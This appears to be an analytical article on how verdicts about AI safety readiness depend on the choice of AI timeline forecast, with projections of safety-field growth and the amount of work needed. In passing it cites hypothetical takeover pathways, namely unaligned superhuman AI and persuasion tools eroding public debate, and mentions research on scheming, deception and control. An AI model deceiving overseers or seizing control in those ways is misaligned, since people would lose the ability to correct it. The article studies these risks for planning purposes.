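# How verdicts on AI safety readiness depend on the choice of AI timeline forecast

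## What is a safety-readiness verdict, and which date does it depend on?

AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, and on keeping people able to correct or stop them when they don't. Much of it is aimed at systems more capable than those now in use, so people who fund, plan or criticize the field often ask whether the research will be far enough along when such systems arrive. A safety-readiness verdict is a claim that AI safety work will, or will not, have reached a stated level before a stated AI milestone. People usually reach one by guessing how fast safety work is growing and extrapolating to the year in which they expect the milestone, but credible forecasts of that year differ by decades.

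A published exchange shows how a verdict on safety readiness can depend on the forecast year. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people) could arrive as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the website Lawfare, that this was too early. Much of the reply was about what 2024 models did badly, and most of that part is now out of date because AI has improved. But Kannegieter also cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automated AI research by 2060 and of full labor automation by the 2100s. Kannegieter then argued that if AGI is three years away, there isn't time to develop enough new safety solutions. If it is a decade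 away, the world gets a decade of progress on safety, from technical work to trust between governments.

The verdict changes between those two claims because the date changes, while the safety field stays the same. Kannegieter remarked that far more people worked on these problems in 2024 than in 2014, but did not estimate how many people work in the field, how fast it is growing or how much work would be enough.

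The choice of survey figure matters too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to that survey in 2023. When asked about machines beating people at every task, instead of every occupation, the respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047. Kannegieter left that figure out, though it would not have defeated the argument, since 2047 is still a long way from 2027. The same respondents also gave a 10% chance of that milestone by 2027, the year in dispute, which is harder to square with the argument.

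### Four inputs and a break-even date

Four numbers make a verdict of this kind explicit:

- S₀, safety capacity now: the amount of safety work available in a year. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person working full time for a year, or several part-timers adding up to that.
- g, the yearly growth rate of that capacity.
- k, the requirement: the multiple of present capacity that counts as enough.
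- T, the arrival date of the milestone.

If capacity grows by the same fraction every year from a starting date t₀, then at a later date t it stands at

S(t) = S₀ × (1 + g)^(t − t₀)

The requirement is k × S₀. Setting the two equal cancels S₀ and leaves (1 + g)^(t − t₀) = k. Taking logarithms gives the date on which capacity reaches the requirement, the break-even date t∗:

t∗ = t₀ + ln(k) / ln(1 + g)

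An arrival before t∗ gives the verdict "not ready", and an arrival after it gives "ready".

Suppose that capacity grows by 21% a year and that twice the present capacity would be enough. Capacity would double in ln(2)/ln(1.21) = 0.693/0.191, or about 3.6 years. If growth is counted from the start of 2025, the break-even date is in August 2028. If ten times the present capacity were needed, growth would take 12.1 years and the break-even date would be in early 2037.

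Because the formula is logarithmic, each doubling of the requirement adds the same 3.6 years, whether from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100. The growth rate has a larger effect. At 10% a year instead of 21%, every wait is exactly twice as long, since 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Present capacity, S₀, does not appear in the formula because k is a multiple of it. If the requirement is instead a fixed number of researchers, the break-even date depends on S₀, and miscounting S₀ by a factor of two shifts the date by one doubling time.

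At 21% annual growth, safety capacity would be 1.8 times its 2024 level after three years and 6.7 times after ten. The change of date in the Lawfare argument therefore changes the verdict only if the required capacity lies between those two figures. Safety would be ready by either date if it needed 1.5 times the 2024 capacity, and by neither if it needed 20 times, though Kannegieter's extra years would still help.

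The formula is crude. It assumes that growth is constant, that people and hours are a good proxy for results, and that the safety field grows at the same pace whether AI is three years away or thirty. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Still, a verdict that doesn't state the four inputs usually relies on them implicitly.

### A forecast is a spread of dates

So far T has been a single year, but serious forecasters usually spread probability over many years. In such a forecast, the median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having happened, and the mode is the most likely year. An 80% interval runs from the date by which the milestone has a 10% chance of having happened to the date by which it has a 90% chance.

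The dates taken from a single forecast can be far apart. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, a detailed 2025 scenario about the arrival of very powerful AI. Kokotajlo's curve, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The peak comes before the median because the curve rises steeply and then has a long right tail. Ord objects to summarizing this forecast as "four years" because nearly everyone will hear "between three and five".

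If the forecast is a distribution, the verdict is also a probability. The chance of "not ready" is the chance that T comes before t∗. Ord splits Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the term that ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. The tenfold requirement at 21% growth has a break-even date in early 2037, so the chance of "not ready" is about 76%. For the doubling, which breaks even in August 2028, it is a little over a quarter. Someone who used only the median of 2030 would reach a flat "not ready" for the tenfold requirement and a flat "ready" for the doubling, and would miss the roughly one-in-four chance of being wrong each time.

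Ord's own forecast, for a loosely defined "transformative AI", has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. Under this forecast, the tenfold requirement has about an even chance of being met.

The year in which a scenario is set is different from a median forecast. Eli Lifland, another AI 2027 author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's estimate moved later during the work, and 2027 became an illustration of an early arrival. Many media outlets still reported it as a precise prediction. Using 2027 in the formula as anyone's median would repeat that mistake.

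### Which event is the deadline?

A date must also refer to a specific event. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then companies deploy it in widely used products and workflows. Later, it transforms society, meaning it measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

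The gaps between the stages vary widely. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that past gaps will hold for AI, partly because capable AI could speed up its own deployment.

Five milestones recur in the forecasts that verdicts rely on. The definitions of the coding and top-expert milestones come from the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027.

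| Milestone | What has to be true | Stage | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Capability exists | AI Futures Project |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability exists | AI Futures Project |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability exists | Grace and colleagues |
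| Full automation of labor | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Capability exists, as worded | Grace and colleagues |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution | Society transformed | Economic and compute-based models |

In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the automated coder comes early in a sequence of milestones. It is followed by an AI that judges which research to pursue as well as the best human researcher does, and later by top-expert-dominating AI, which is a broader milestone. A verdict set against the automated coder therefore has an earlier deadline than one set against top-expert-dominating AI, even within one person's forecast. The group also states that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government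 stepping in to slow it, so a verdict that uses its dates depends on that assumption too.

HLMI and full automation of labor should arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. Yet the survey respondents put them 69 years apart, at 2047 and 2116. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. The wording of the survey doesn't support this explanation, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". In the survey's preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) allow that some respondents may have considered adoption anyway. They also suggest other possible causes, such as the effect of thinking through particular jobs first, but say they don't know what accounts for the gap. Anyone who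 takes 2116 as the deadline for safety work is therefore relying on a forecast that the researchers who collected it can't fully interpret.

Labels change meaning elsewhere too. Sarma and colleagues describe HLMI in one place as machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another as AI that does most professions about as well as a typical person, which is a much less demanding standard. The term "transformative AI" is defined even more loosely. Some modelers take it to mean a tenfold speedup of economic growth. Ord uses it for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

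The choice of stage alone can decide a verdict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because they are predicting different things. The break-even date for the tenfold requirement is early 2037, so the verdict is "not ready" using the 2030 date and "ready" using the 2045 date.

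For safety work, the researcher's date is the better guide. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI can do, because a dangerous capability can have consequences before it is widely used. They add that a system could be dangerous in cyberattacks, biological research or persuasion while still falling well short of AGI on any definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety frameworks that call for extra protection when a model shows particular dangerous capabilities, regardless of its general intelligence. On this view, some kinds of safety work may need to be finished even before the automated coder arrives.

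In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues for an even earlier deadline, the point of no return. This is the day on which people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, and it may come years before any classic milestone. In one example, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it (make its goals match what people want), and rivals are about to build their own. In another, weak and narrow AIs earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown, while safety techniques fall behind. In the third, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments can't take the problem seriously. A companion essay, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, concludes that the point of no return is reasonably likely to come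 before world economic growth visibly speeds up, though it calls its arguments inconclusive. If that is right, an economic milestone is a poor deadline for safety work.

The idea seems correct, but it does not give a date, because when it becomes too late depends on what one still hopes to do. A new training method has to be ready before the training run that would use it, while a monitoring tool can come later, and negotiations for a treaty may have to start years before either. Kokotajlo himself allows that influence might decline over several years instead of disappearing on one day.

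A simpler correction is to add the time that research results take to reach the people who can use them. The test should then be whether t∗ plus that lag comes before the deadline. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years from the first plan to real influence, and he lists doctorates, new research fields and new organizations as other work that is slow to produce results. With a five-year lag and 21% growth, the tenfold requirement is met in early 2042 instead of early 2037. Equivalently, only the capacity reached five years before the deadline counts in full, which is less than two-fifths of the capacity at the deadline. The lag is probably shorter than five years for a monitoring technique that a company can adopt within weeks, and longer for founding a field.

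Even for a fixed event, the forecast date can change. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. For someone who thinks doubling safety capacity would be enough, break-even is in August 2028, so that revision changes the verdict from "ready" to "not ready" by a margin of weeks, without any news about safety research.

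### Where the dates come from

Most of the arrival dates in use come from four kinds of forecast. Compute-anchored models estimate how much computing power a milestone would take, adjusted for better algorithms, and project when developers will have it. A recent example is *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Scenarios such as AI 2027 describe one path in detail and acknowledge that such a specific story is unlikely to come true as written. Expert surveys combine many AI researchers' dates and probabilities into one curve. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the predictions of a large crowd on questions narrow enough to settle. Sarma and colleagues think this narrowness probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

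## How fast is AI safety research growing, and how far can the growth be projected?

The growth rate of 21% a year comes from Stephen McAleese's September 2025 count. He put the field at about 600 FTEs of technical research and about 500 of non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. Nobody seems to have published a comparable headcount since, so the growth estimate depends heavily on this one.

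McAleese used an AI search tool to find organizations, then estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published work. He called the final numbers intuitive guesses. The technical list had 70 organizations, and those still active had 620 FTEs. The total was 604 in a later version, after readers had spotted a duplicate entry. He estimated growth by fitting exponential curves to the totals for 2010 to 2025, which gave 21% a year for technical FTEs and 24% for technical organizations.

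### How many people does the count miss?

People who knew particular organizations soon found both undercounts and overcounts. The list gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley 10 technical FTEs, but a researcher there estimated 18. It gave Google DeepMind 30, but someone else thought its safety team had passed 40. The non-technical list gave Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, but a staff member guessed that only a quarter of the centre's work was about the governance of transformative AI.

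A larger problem is that McAleese counted people at organizations known for AI safety, which leaves out academics who do safety research without using the label, and many Chinese groups. The omission could be large. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five companies and six US universities. The universities produced 795 of them, about two-thirds. "Reliability" includes a good deal that McAleese wouldn't count, but the sample also leaves out most universities.

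McAleese's revisions also suggest that his counts are too low. In his 2022 version, he estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and in his 2025 version he raised the estimate for that year to more than 100. One reader reasoned that if each new version adds people who had already been in the field for years, the current one is probably missing some too. The reader estimated that the true number of technical researchers is 50 to 100% higher than the current count, which would make it 900 to 1,200. I would not rely on the exact range, because part of the upward revision came from a change in how McAleese filled in past years.

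If a count misses the same share of researchers every year, the undercount matters only if the requirement is a fixed number of researchers. If the missing share has been changing, the estimated growth rate is wrong too.

### How solid is the 21%?

McAleese had estimates of each organization's size in 2025 but not in earlier years, so he used the 2025 size for every year since the organization's founding. His count therefore includes 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. This method makes the early totals too high and the growth curve too flat. McAleese accepted that his figure of about 50 for 2015 was too high after someone who had been around at the time guessed 30 at most.

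The growth estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Counting the listed organizations that existed in 2022 at their 2025 sizes gives about 405 technical FTEs for 2022, and growth of only 15% a year to reach 620 in 2025. In a 2022 model, McAleese assumed instead that an organization starts with one person and grows linearly to its present size. Applied to the same list, with closed organizations left at full size, that assumption gives about 165 FTEs for 2022 and growth of 55% a year. It probably errs in the opposite direction, overstating growth, because some organizations hire quickly and then stop.

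McAleese's original 2022 count falls between these two reconstructions. He found 300 technical FTEs in 2022 and 600 in 2025, growth of 26% a year. Comparing the two counts avoids backdating, but he searched more thoroughly the second time, so some of the apparent growth may come from better coverage.

The same comparison is much less useful for non-technical work. An increase from 100 FTEs to 500 would be 71% a year, but the 2025 list has 294 FTEs at organizations that already existed in 2022, so a longer list probably explains much of the jump. McAleese also gives a growth rate of about 30% for non-technical work, alongside a linear model that he says fits the data well. These are inconsistent, because a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling. The 30% looks like an average between the endpoints, since going from 10 FTEs in 2010 to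 500 in 15 years works out at 30% compounded. Those first 10 FTEs all come from backdating DeepMind's present governance staff. A straight line between the same points adds about 33 people a year, which would be less than 7% growth in 2026. It makes more sense to project technical work alone.

The predictions of such a curve have been tested once. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, and he counted 604, a quarter more. Part of the excess again comes from the longer list. The error equals about one year of growth, which is small for a three-year forecast but enough to change a verdict that depends on a margin of months.

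### Why do papers grow so much faster than people?

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Their number grew by 107% a year, five times McAleese's rate.

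Part of this growth comes from the conferences themselves, which accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, an increase of 24% a year. That rate is normal for AI. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) found that papers at five leading conferences grew from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, or about 26% a year. The remaining 67% a year in Silva's data comes from safety papers making up a growing share of the total.

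A loose definition of safety does not explain the gap between papers and people, because Silva chose a narrow one. It covered only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and general work on robustness and reliability went in a separate class. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had earlier classified papers from overlapping conferences under a broader definition. Silva's safety class included only 27% of the papers they labeled as safety.

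The narrow definition may exaggerate growth. Silva's method first screened papers generously, then applied a stricter check that safety was a real goal of the paper. Counting every paper that passed the first screening raises safety's share by 1.5 to 2 percentage points in every year. The 2020 share rises from 0.5% to between 2% and 2.5%, and growth in the number of safety papers falls from 107% to roughly 60% a year. The strict check is also the least certain label in the study. A second model agreed with it in 85% of cases, but much of that agreement could have been chance.

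Even 60% is well above 21%, most likely because Silva's total includes papers by people outside safety organizations. A doctoral student who writes one paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) adds to Silva's total without adding anyone to McAleese's list of organizations. Thousands of machine learning researchers can try a safety topic for a few months, so the number of papers can grow far faster than safety organizations can hire.

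Relabeling probably contributes too. Under Silva's rules, research on attacks against image classifiers counts as reliability, while research on attacks against language models counts as safety. A group that switched from one to the other when chatbots became popular would appear as new safety research, even if its people and methods stayed much the same. The change is partly substantive, because the work now concerns the systems that people worry about. But it is a one-time shift, so a growth rate that includes it will not last.

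Other paper counts also show growth but can't establish its rate. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023 and kept 383 papers, with yearly numbers rising since 2016. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and Silva would class much of that work as reliability.

Growth also differed widely between subfields. Silva's percentages imply that agent foundations, the theoretical study of how ideal agents reason and choose, grew from about six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside models, grew to around 400 papers a year, but its share of the total fell. Most of the growth was in work on attacking, defending and constraining language models. Over the six years, only 28 papers were mainly about any of four topics close to the catastrophic risks: AI control (keeping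 an untrusted model from doing harm), scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biological risk.

McAleese's list shows a different pattern for evaluations, with 100 FTEs, all at three organizations founded in 2023: METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. They publish much of their work in reports outside conference proceedings, so paper counts measure it poorly. A verdict about a subfield requires that subfield's own growth rate, and the numbers for several subfields are too small to estimate one.

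### What changed in 2026?

Funding for safety work has grown even faster than the number of papers. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In September 2026, the organization was on track to commit more than $1 billion for the year.

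Other funders are expanding as well. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 of them. For the 11 with figures in both years, donations total about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.7 billion in 2026. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, when one funder gives through another, but a tripling still seems about right.

Headcount will rise more slowly than this. Many of the grants cover several years, and Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to spend more on computing power and higher salaries, neither of which adds people. It also notes that organizations need time to hire and plan. Even so, some planned expansions far exceed 21%. Redwood Research, which has 10 FTEs in McAleese's list, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity. BlueDot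 Impact, which trains people for the field and makes small grants, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year.

Training programs have expanded too. According to Ryan Kidd, MATS, the largest research fellowship, has produced 446 alumni in three and a half years and takes 100 fellows twice a year. For 2026, it planned to increase those two cohorts to 120 fellows each and add a third cohort in the fall, and MATS (2026) confirmed the move to three cohorts a year. A rough estimate from spring 2026 was that all the research fellowships together would graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. A field of 600 people growing at 21% a year needs only 126 more people in a year, plus replacements for those who leave.

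It is less clear how many graduates stay in the field. Kidd reports that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety, but MATS is unusually selective. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyzes more than 600 alumni of several programs, but it covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn and describes its figures as directional. Still, a shortage of junior applicants doesn't seem to be limiting growth. Hiring managers mostly report a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise them, and funding can't quickly produce more of those researchers.

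The estimates of growth so far compare as follows.

| Measure | Period | From | To | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs, each organization at its 2025 size | 2022–2025 | 405 | 620 | 15% |
| Technical FTEs, McAleese's fitted curve | 2010–2025 | n/a | n/a | 21% |
| Technical FTEs, two separate counts | 2022–2025 | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Technical FTEs, each organization growing steadily from one person | 2022–2025 | 165 | 620 | 55% |
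| Safety papers, first screening | 2020–2025 | about 140–175 | about 1,600–1,700 | about 60% |
| Safety papers, strict count | 2020–2025 | 34 | 1,282 | 107% |
| Largest funder's commitments | 2024–2025 | $168 million | $351 million | 109% |

For the years up to 2025, 21 to 26% is a reasonable estimate of growth in full-time technical staff. Total capacity probably grew faster, because the headcount excludes part-time contributors, and the papers suggest their number rose steeply. Growth in 2026 is probably faster still, though nobody has measured it.

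### Three projections

A projection at 21% and another at 26% cover the headcount estimates. A third path should allow for the possibility that the 2026 expansion is real and lasts for some years, without letting it run forever. A logistic curve does this: it starts out almost exponential and slows as it approaches a ceiling. With first-year growth of 60%, close to the higher headcount estimate and the looser paper count, and a ceiling of 20 times the 2025 level, capacity t years after the start of 2025 is

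S(t) = S₀ × 20 / (1 + 19e^(−0.5t))

The ceiling is an assumption. It corresponds to 12,000 technical FTEs, and no data say that the field would stop there.

The table gives capacity at the start of each year as a multiple of the 2025 level. The numbers in brackets are FTEs, assuming the field began with 600.

| Start of year | 21% a year | 26% a year | 60% at first, leveling off |
|---|---|---|---|
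| 2028 | 1.8 (1,060) | 2.0 (1,200) | 3.8 (2,290) |
| 2031 | 3.1 (1,880) | 4.0 (2,400) | 10.3 (6,170) |
| 2037 | 9.8 (5,910) | 16 (9,610) | 19 (11,460) |
| 2047 | 66 (39,800) | 161 (96,900) | 20 (12,000) |

Capacity reaches ten times its 2025 level in late 2030 on the leveling path and at the end of 2034 with 26% growth, compared with early 2037 at 21%. These dates may all be slightly early, because McAleese counted in September 2025 and projecting from that month would move them about eight months later.

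The leveling path stays ahead of the 26% path until late 2037 and of the 21% path until 2040. Doubling the ceiling to 40 raises the projection only slightly for 2028 (from 3.8 to 4.1 times the 2025 level) and by about a third for 2031 (from 10.3 to 13.6), but nearly doubles it for 2037. The starting growth rate matters most for early deadlines and the ceiling for late ones.

Exponential growth stops being credible at different times for different measures. For papers, this happens very soon. If safety papers and total papers both kept their 2020–2025 growth rates, safety papers would outnumber total papers by 2031, which is impossible. For headcount, a tenfold rise by 2037 is plausible, since AI research as a whole grew tenfold between 2014 and 2024 by Coakley and colleagues' count. The projections for 2047 are less credible. Extending the trend that Coakley and colleagues found to that year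 would give those five conferences about 2.4 million papers annually. The historical growth rate becomes a poor guide somewhere between ten and twenty times the field's present size, a range the field would enter in the mid-to-late 2030s if it grew 21 to 26% a year. For 2047, the projections support little more than "at least ten times the 2025 level", and even that assumes funding doesn't collapse.

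Fast growth also raises the share of newcomers in a field. If no one leaves, a field growing at 21% a year has 44% of its people in their first three years. That share is half at 26% growth and would be about three-quarters at a steady 60%. With more newcomers and senior supervisors already scarce, the 2,290 FTEs projected for 2028 on the leveling path would probably accomplish less per person than the 600 did in 2025. All three paths also assume that growth doesn't respond to AI progress, although Coefficient Giving cites shorter timelines as one reason for spending more.

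## How much safety work would be enough?

Judging readiness requires knowing how much safety work is needed as well as how fast the field is growing, and nobody has established how much is needed. People who want a figure usually borrow the headcount of some past project. Others compare safety research with capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful) or name a result that safety work should achieve. These standards can lead to different conclusions even about whether extra time helps.

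### Headcounts from past projects

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) mainly measures the size of the AI safety field, but readers soon began discussing how big the field should be. One compared its roughly 600 technical FTEs with the UK's 690,900 green jobs in 2023, and another objected that green jobs are not research jobs. McAleese replied that it is hard to choose a comparison, because the law of gravitation took one person, Newton, while the Apollo program took about 400,000. He then picked four more recent technical projects with specific goals.

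| Project | People | Multiple of the 2025 technical field |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law of gravitation | 1 | 0.002 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, researchers | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| ITER fusion experiment, engineers and scientists | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Human Genome Project, researchers | 3,000 | 5 |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider, researchers on site | 3,000 | 5 |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider, collaborators worldwide | 15,000 | 25 |
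| Apollo program | 400,000 | 667 |

From these, McAleese concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000, that is about three to eight times the 2025 technical workforce. The figures are rough because he got them from ChatGPT with web search, but the comparison would still be flawed with better figures.

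Making progress is a weaker standard than finishing by a deadline. ITER began in 2006 and is still unfinished, so a few thousand people have not been enough to complete it in twenty years. The smallest and largest headcounts are also misleading, because Newton built on decades of other people's astronomy and much of the Apollo workforce made hardware. Including the vaccine's 3,000 manufacturing and logistics workers, as the Apollo count does, would raise its total from 2,000 to 5,000.

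Headcount also doesn't measure how long the work took. If the Human Genome Project had 3,000 researchers for all of its 13 years, it used 39,000 person-years. 2,000 vaccine researchers working for a year would use 2,000 person-years, about a twentieth as much, although the two teams were of similar size.

*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the person-years spent on AI safety with those spent on earlier engineering problems. It uses a scale of how hard alignment might be, drawn by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, that runs from trivial through the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP (a famous question in theoretical computer science) to impossible. The essay estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that all of rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. Its estimate for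 AI safety so far is 3,600 to 27,000, with a middle value of about 10,000. If the middle value is right, a problem as hard as steam engine safety would take 1.5 to 3 times the work done so far, and one as hard as Apollo would take about 350 times.

Language models produced these estimates too, and they disagreed about AI safety by a factor of two or more. The essay then compares AI safety with what each older field had achieved after about 10,000 person-years. Steam safety reached that total in the 1880s, when it was nearly finished. Rocketry reached it in about 1950, when the US had test-fired captured V-2 rockets and a Moon landing seemed generations away. The essay places AI safety between the two, and its guess is that the field is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding routine, laborious work.

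That guess is an impression, and other well-informed people have different ones. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that there is little evidence so far to rule out an Apollo-sized problem.

If the field grows at a constant rate, a guess that 10% of the work is done is equivalent to k = 10, and a guess of 20% to k = 5. This is because the total work done so far is proportional to present capacity, so ten times the total goes with ten times the capacity. The equivalence fails if growth speeds up, because accumulated work lags behind headcount. After five years at 50% a year instead of 20%, the workforce would be 7.6 times as large, but the total work done only 4 times as large. Ten times the total work would take about seven and a half years and a workforce 21 times the present size. A headcount requirement is therefore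 too low for a field that has only just started to grow fast.

A shared weakness of these comparisons is that the engineers could learn from failure. Boilers exploded and rockets crashed, and people built better ones. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to the optimistic end of Olah's scale, points out that methods which work on today's AI may not carry over to AI that can out-think its designers. If they don't, even an easy problem could end in disaster. One reader of McAleese's count concluded from the uncertainty that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. That is a good reason for funders to aim above their best guess, though it doesn't change the guess itself.

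### Keeping pace with capabilities research

A fixed multiple is a suitable target only if the problem stays the same size. If more powerful AI needs more safety work, a minimum ratio of safety to capabilities research may be a better target. Another reader of McAleese's count estimated that capabilities research is growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety staff.

If safety grows at a rate g and capabilities research at a rate c, the ratio is multiplied each year by

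(1 + g) / (1 + c)

With g at 21%, the ratio falls by 7% a year if c is 30%, which would leave it at 49% of its 2025 level by the start of 2035. If c is 40%, the ratio falls by 14% a year and would be at 23% of its 2025 level by then.

If the 2025 ratio is too low, it never becomes high enough, so there is no break-even date. If the 2025 ratio is more than enough, the verdict is "ready" for an arrival before the break-even date and "not ready" for one after it. In both cases, a later arrival makes the situation worse. Kannegieter's argument that a decade is better than three years fails under this standard, unless safety work can be made to grow faster than capabilities work.

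The evidence for the two rates is weaker than the arithmetic that uses them. The 30 to 40% figure was the reader's impression from an earlier version of *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours. The current version reports that OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, which is roughly 80% a year, and that the number of machine learning papers doubles every two years, which is 41% a year. 80,000 Hours considers a research workforce that doubles every one to three years, or 26 to 100% growth a year. It also warns that it is hard to say who is truly advancing capabilities.

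*Trends in economic inputs to AI* reports that, as of 2025, staff numbers were growing by 100% a year at OpenAI, 140% at Anthropic and 40% at Google DeepMind. Data from Epoch AI imply 70% for OpenAI and 200% for Anthropic. All of these figures include sales, legal and administrative staff, and the sources disagree on the totals. Market research firms put OpenAI's headcount at about 7,400 in 2025, more than twice the number 80,000 Hours reports for March of that year.

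These growth rates also can't last. If OpenAI kept doubling, it would have about 32 billion employees by 2047. 80,000 Hours expects growth in the research workforce to slow in the early 2030s as talent runs short. The claim that safety falls further behind every year is therefore most credible for the next few years, and much less credible if advanced AI arrives in the 2040s.

Safety's share of papers rose steeply in Silva's count, so on that measure safety research is gaining ground. Staff numbers suggest that it is losing ground, but they compare safety researchers with everyone a company employs. Nobody seems to have compared safety researchers with capabilities researchers alone.

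The recent expansion of funding could also reverse the trend temporarily. If safety work follows the path that starts at 60% growth and levels off, while capabilities research grows by 35% a year, the ratio of safety work to capabilities research would rise to 1.7 times its 2025 level in early 2030, then return to that level by mid-2034. The later fall deserves little weight because it results from assuming a ceiling only for safety work.

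Some types of safety work probably need to keep pace with AI development more than others. A training method that makes models honest could serve every company, however many engineers they hire. But each new model needs its own evaluation, and more capable models take longer to test. Requiring a set ratio of safety work to AI development therefore makes sense for evaluations and monitoring, but is a poor fit for basic research.

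### Results instead of people

A requirement can also be defined as a result to achieve. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set the company the goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The longer-term aim was a kind of MRI scan for AI that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power even when a model's behavior looked fine. Amodei was willing to bet strongly on achieving this within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035.

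Amodei also thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could come as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, the scan would arrive at least three years too late. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability, but even the whole lead would not close a three-year gap. Researchers had found only 30 million features (patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts) in one medium-sized model, and he believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

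By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards, the documents that companies publish about new models. This is progress, because the methods are now part of how Anthropic assesses its models, but it doesn't show that they catch most problems. Testing that would require planting or finding a known set of problems and measuring what share the methods detect. Amodei's essay describes a small test like this, in which several teams found a flaw that colleagues had deliberately put into a model, and interpretability tools helped some of the teams find it. He never defined "reliably" or "most", so people could disagree about whether Anthropic has met the target even after the date has passed.

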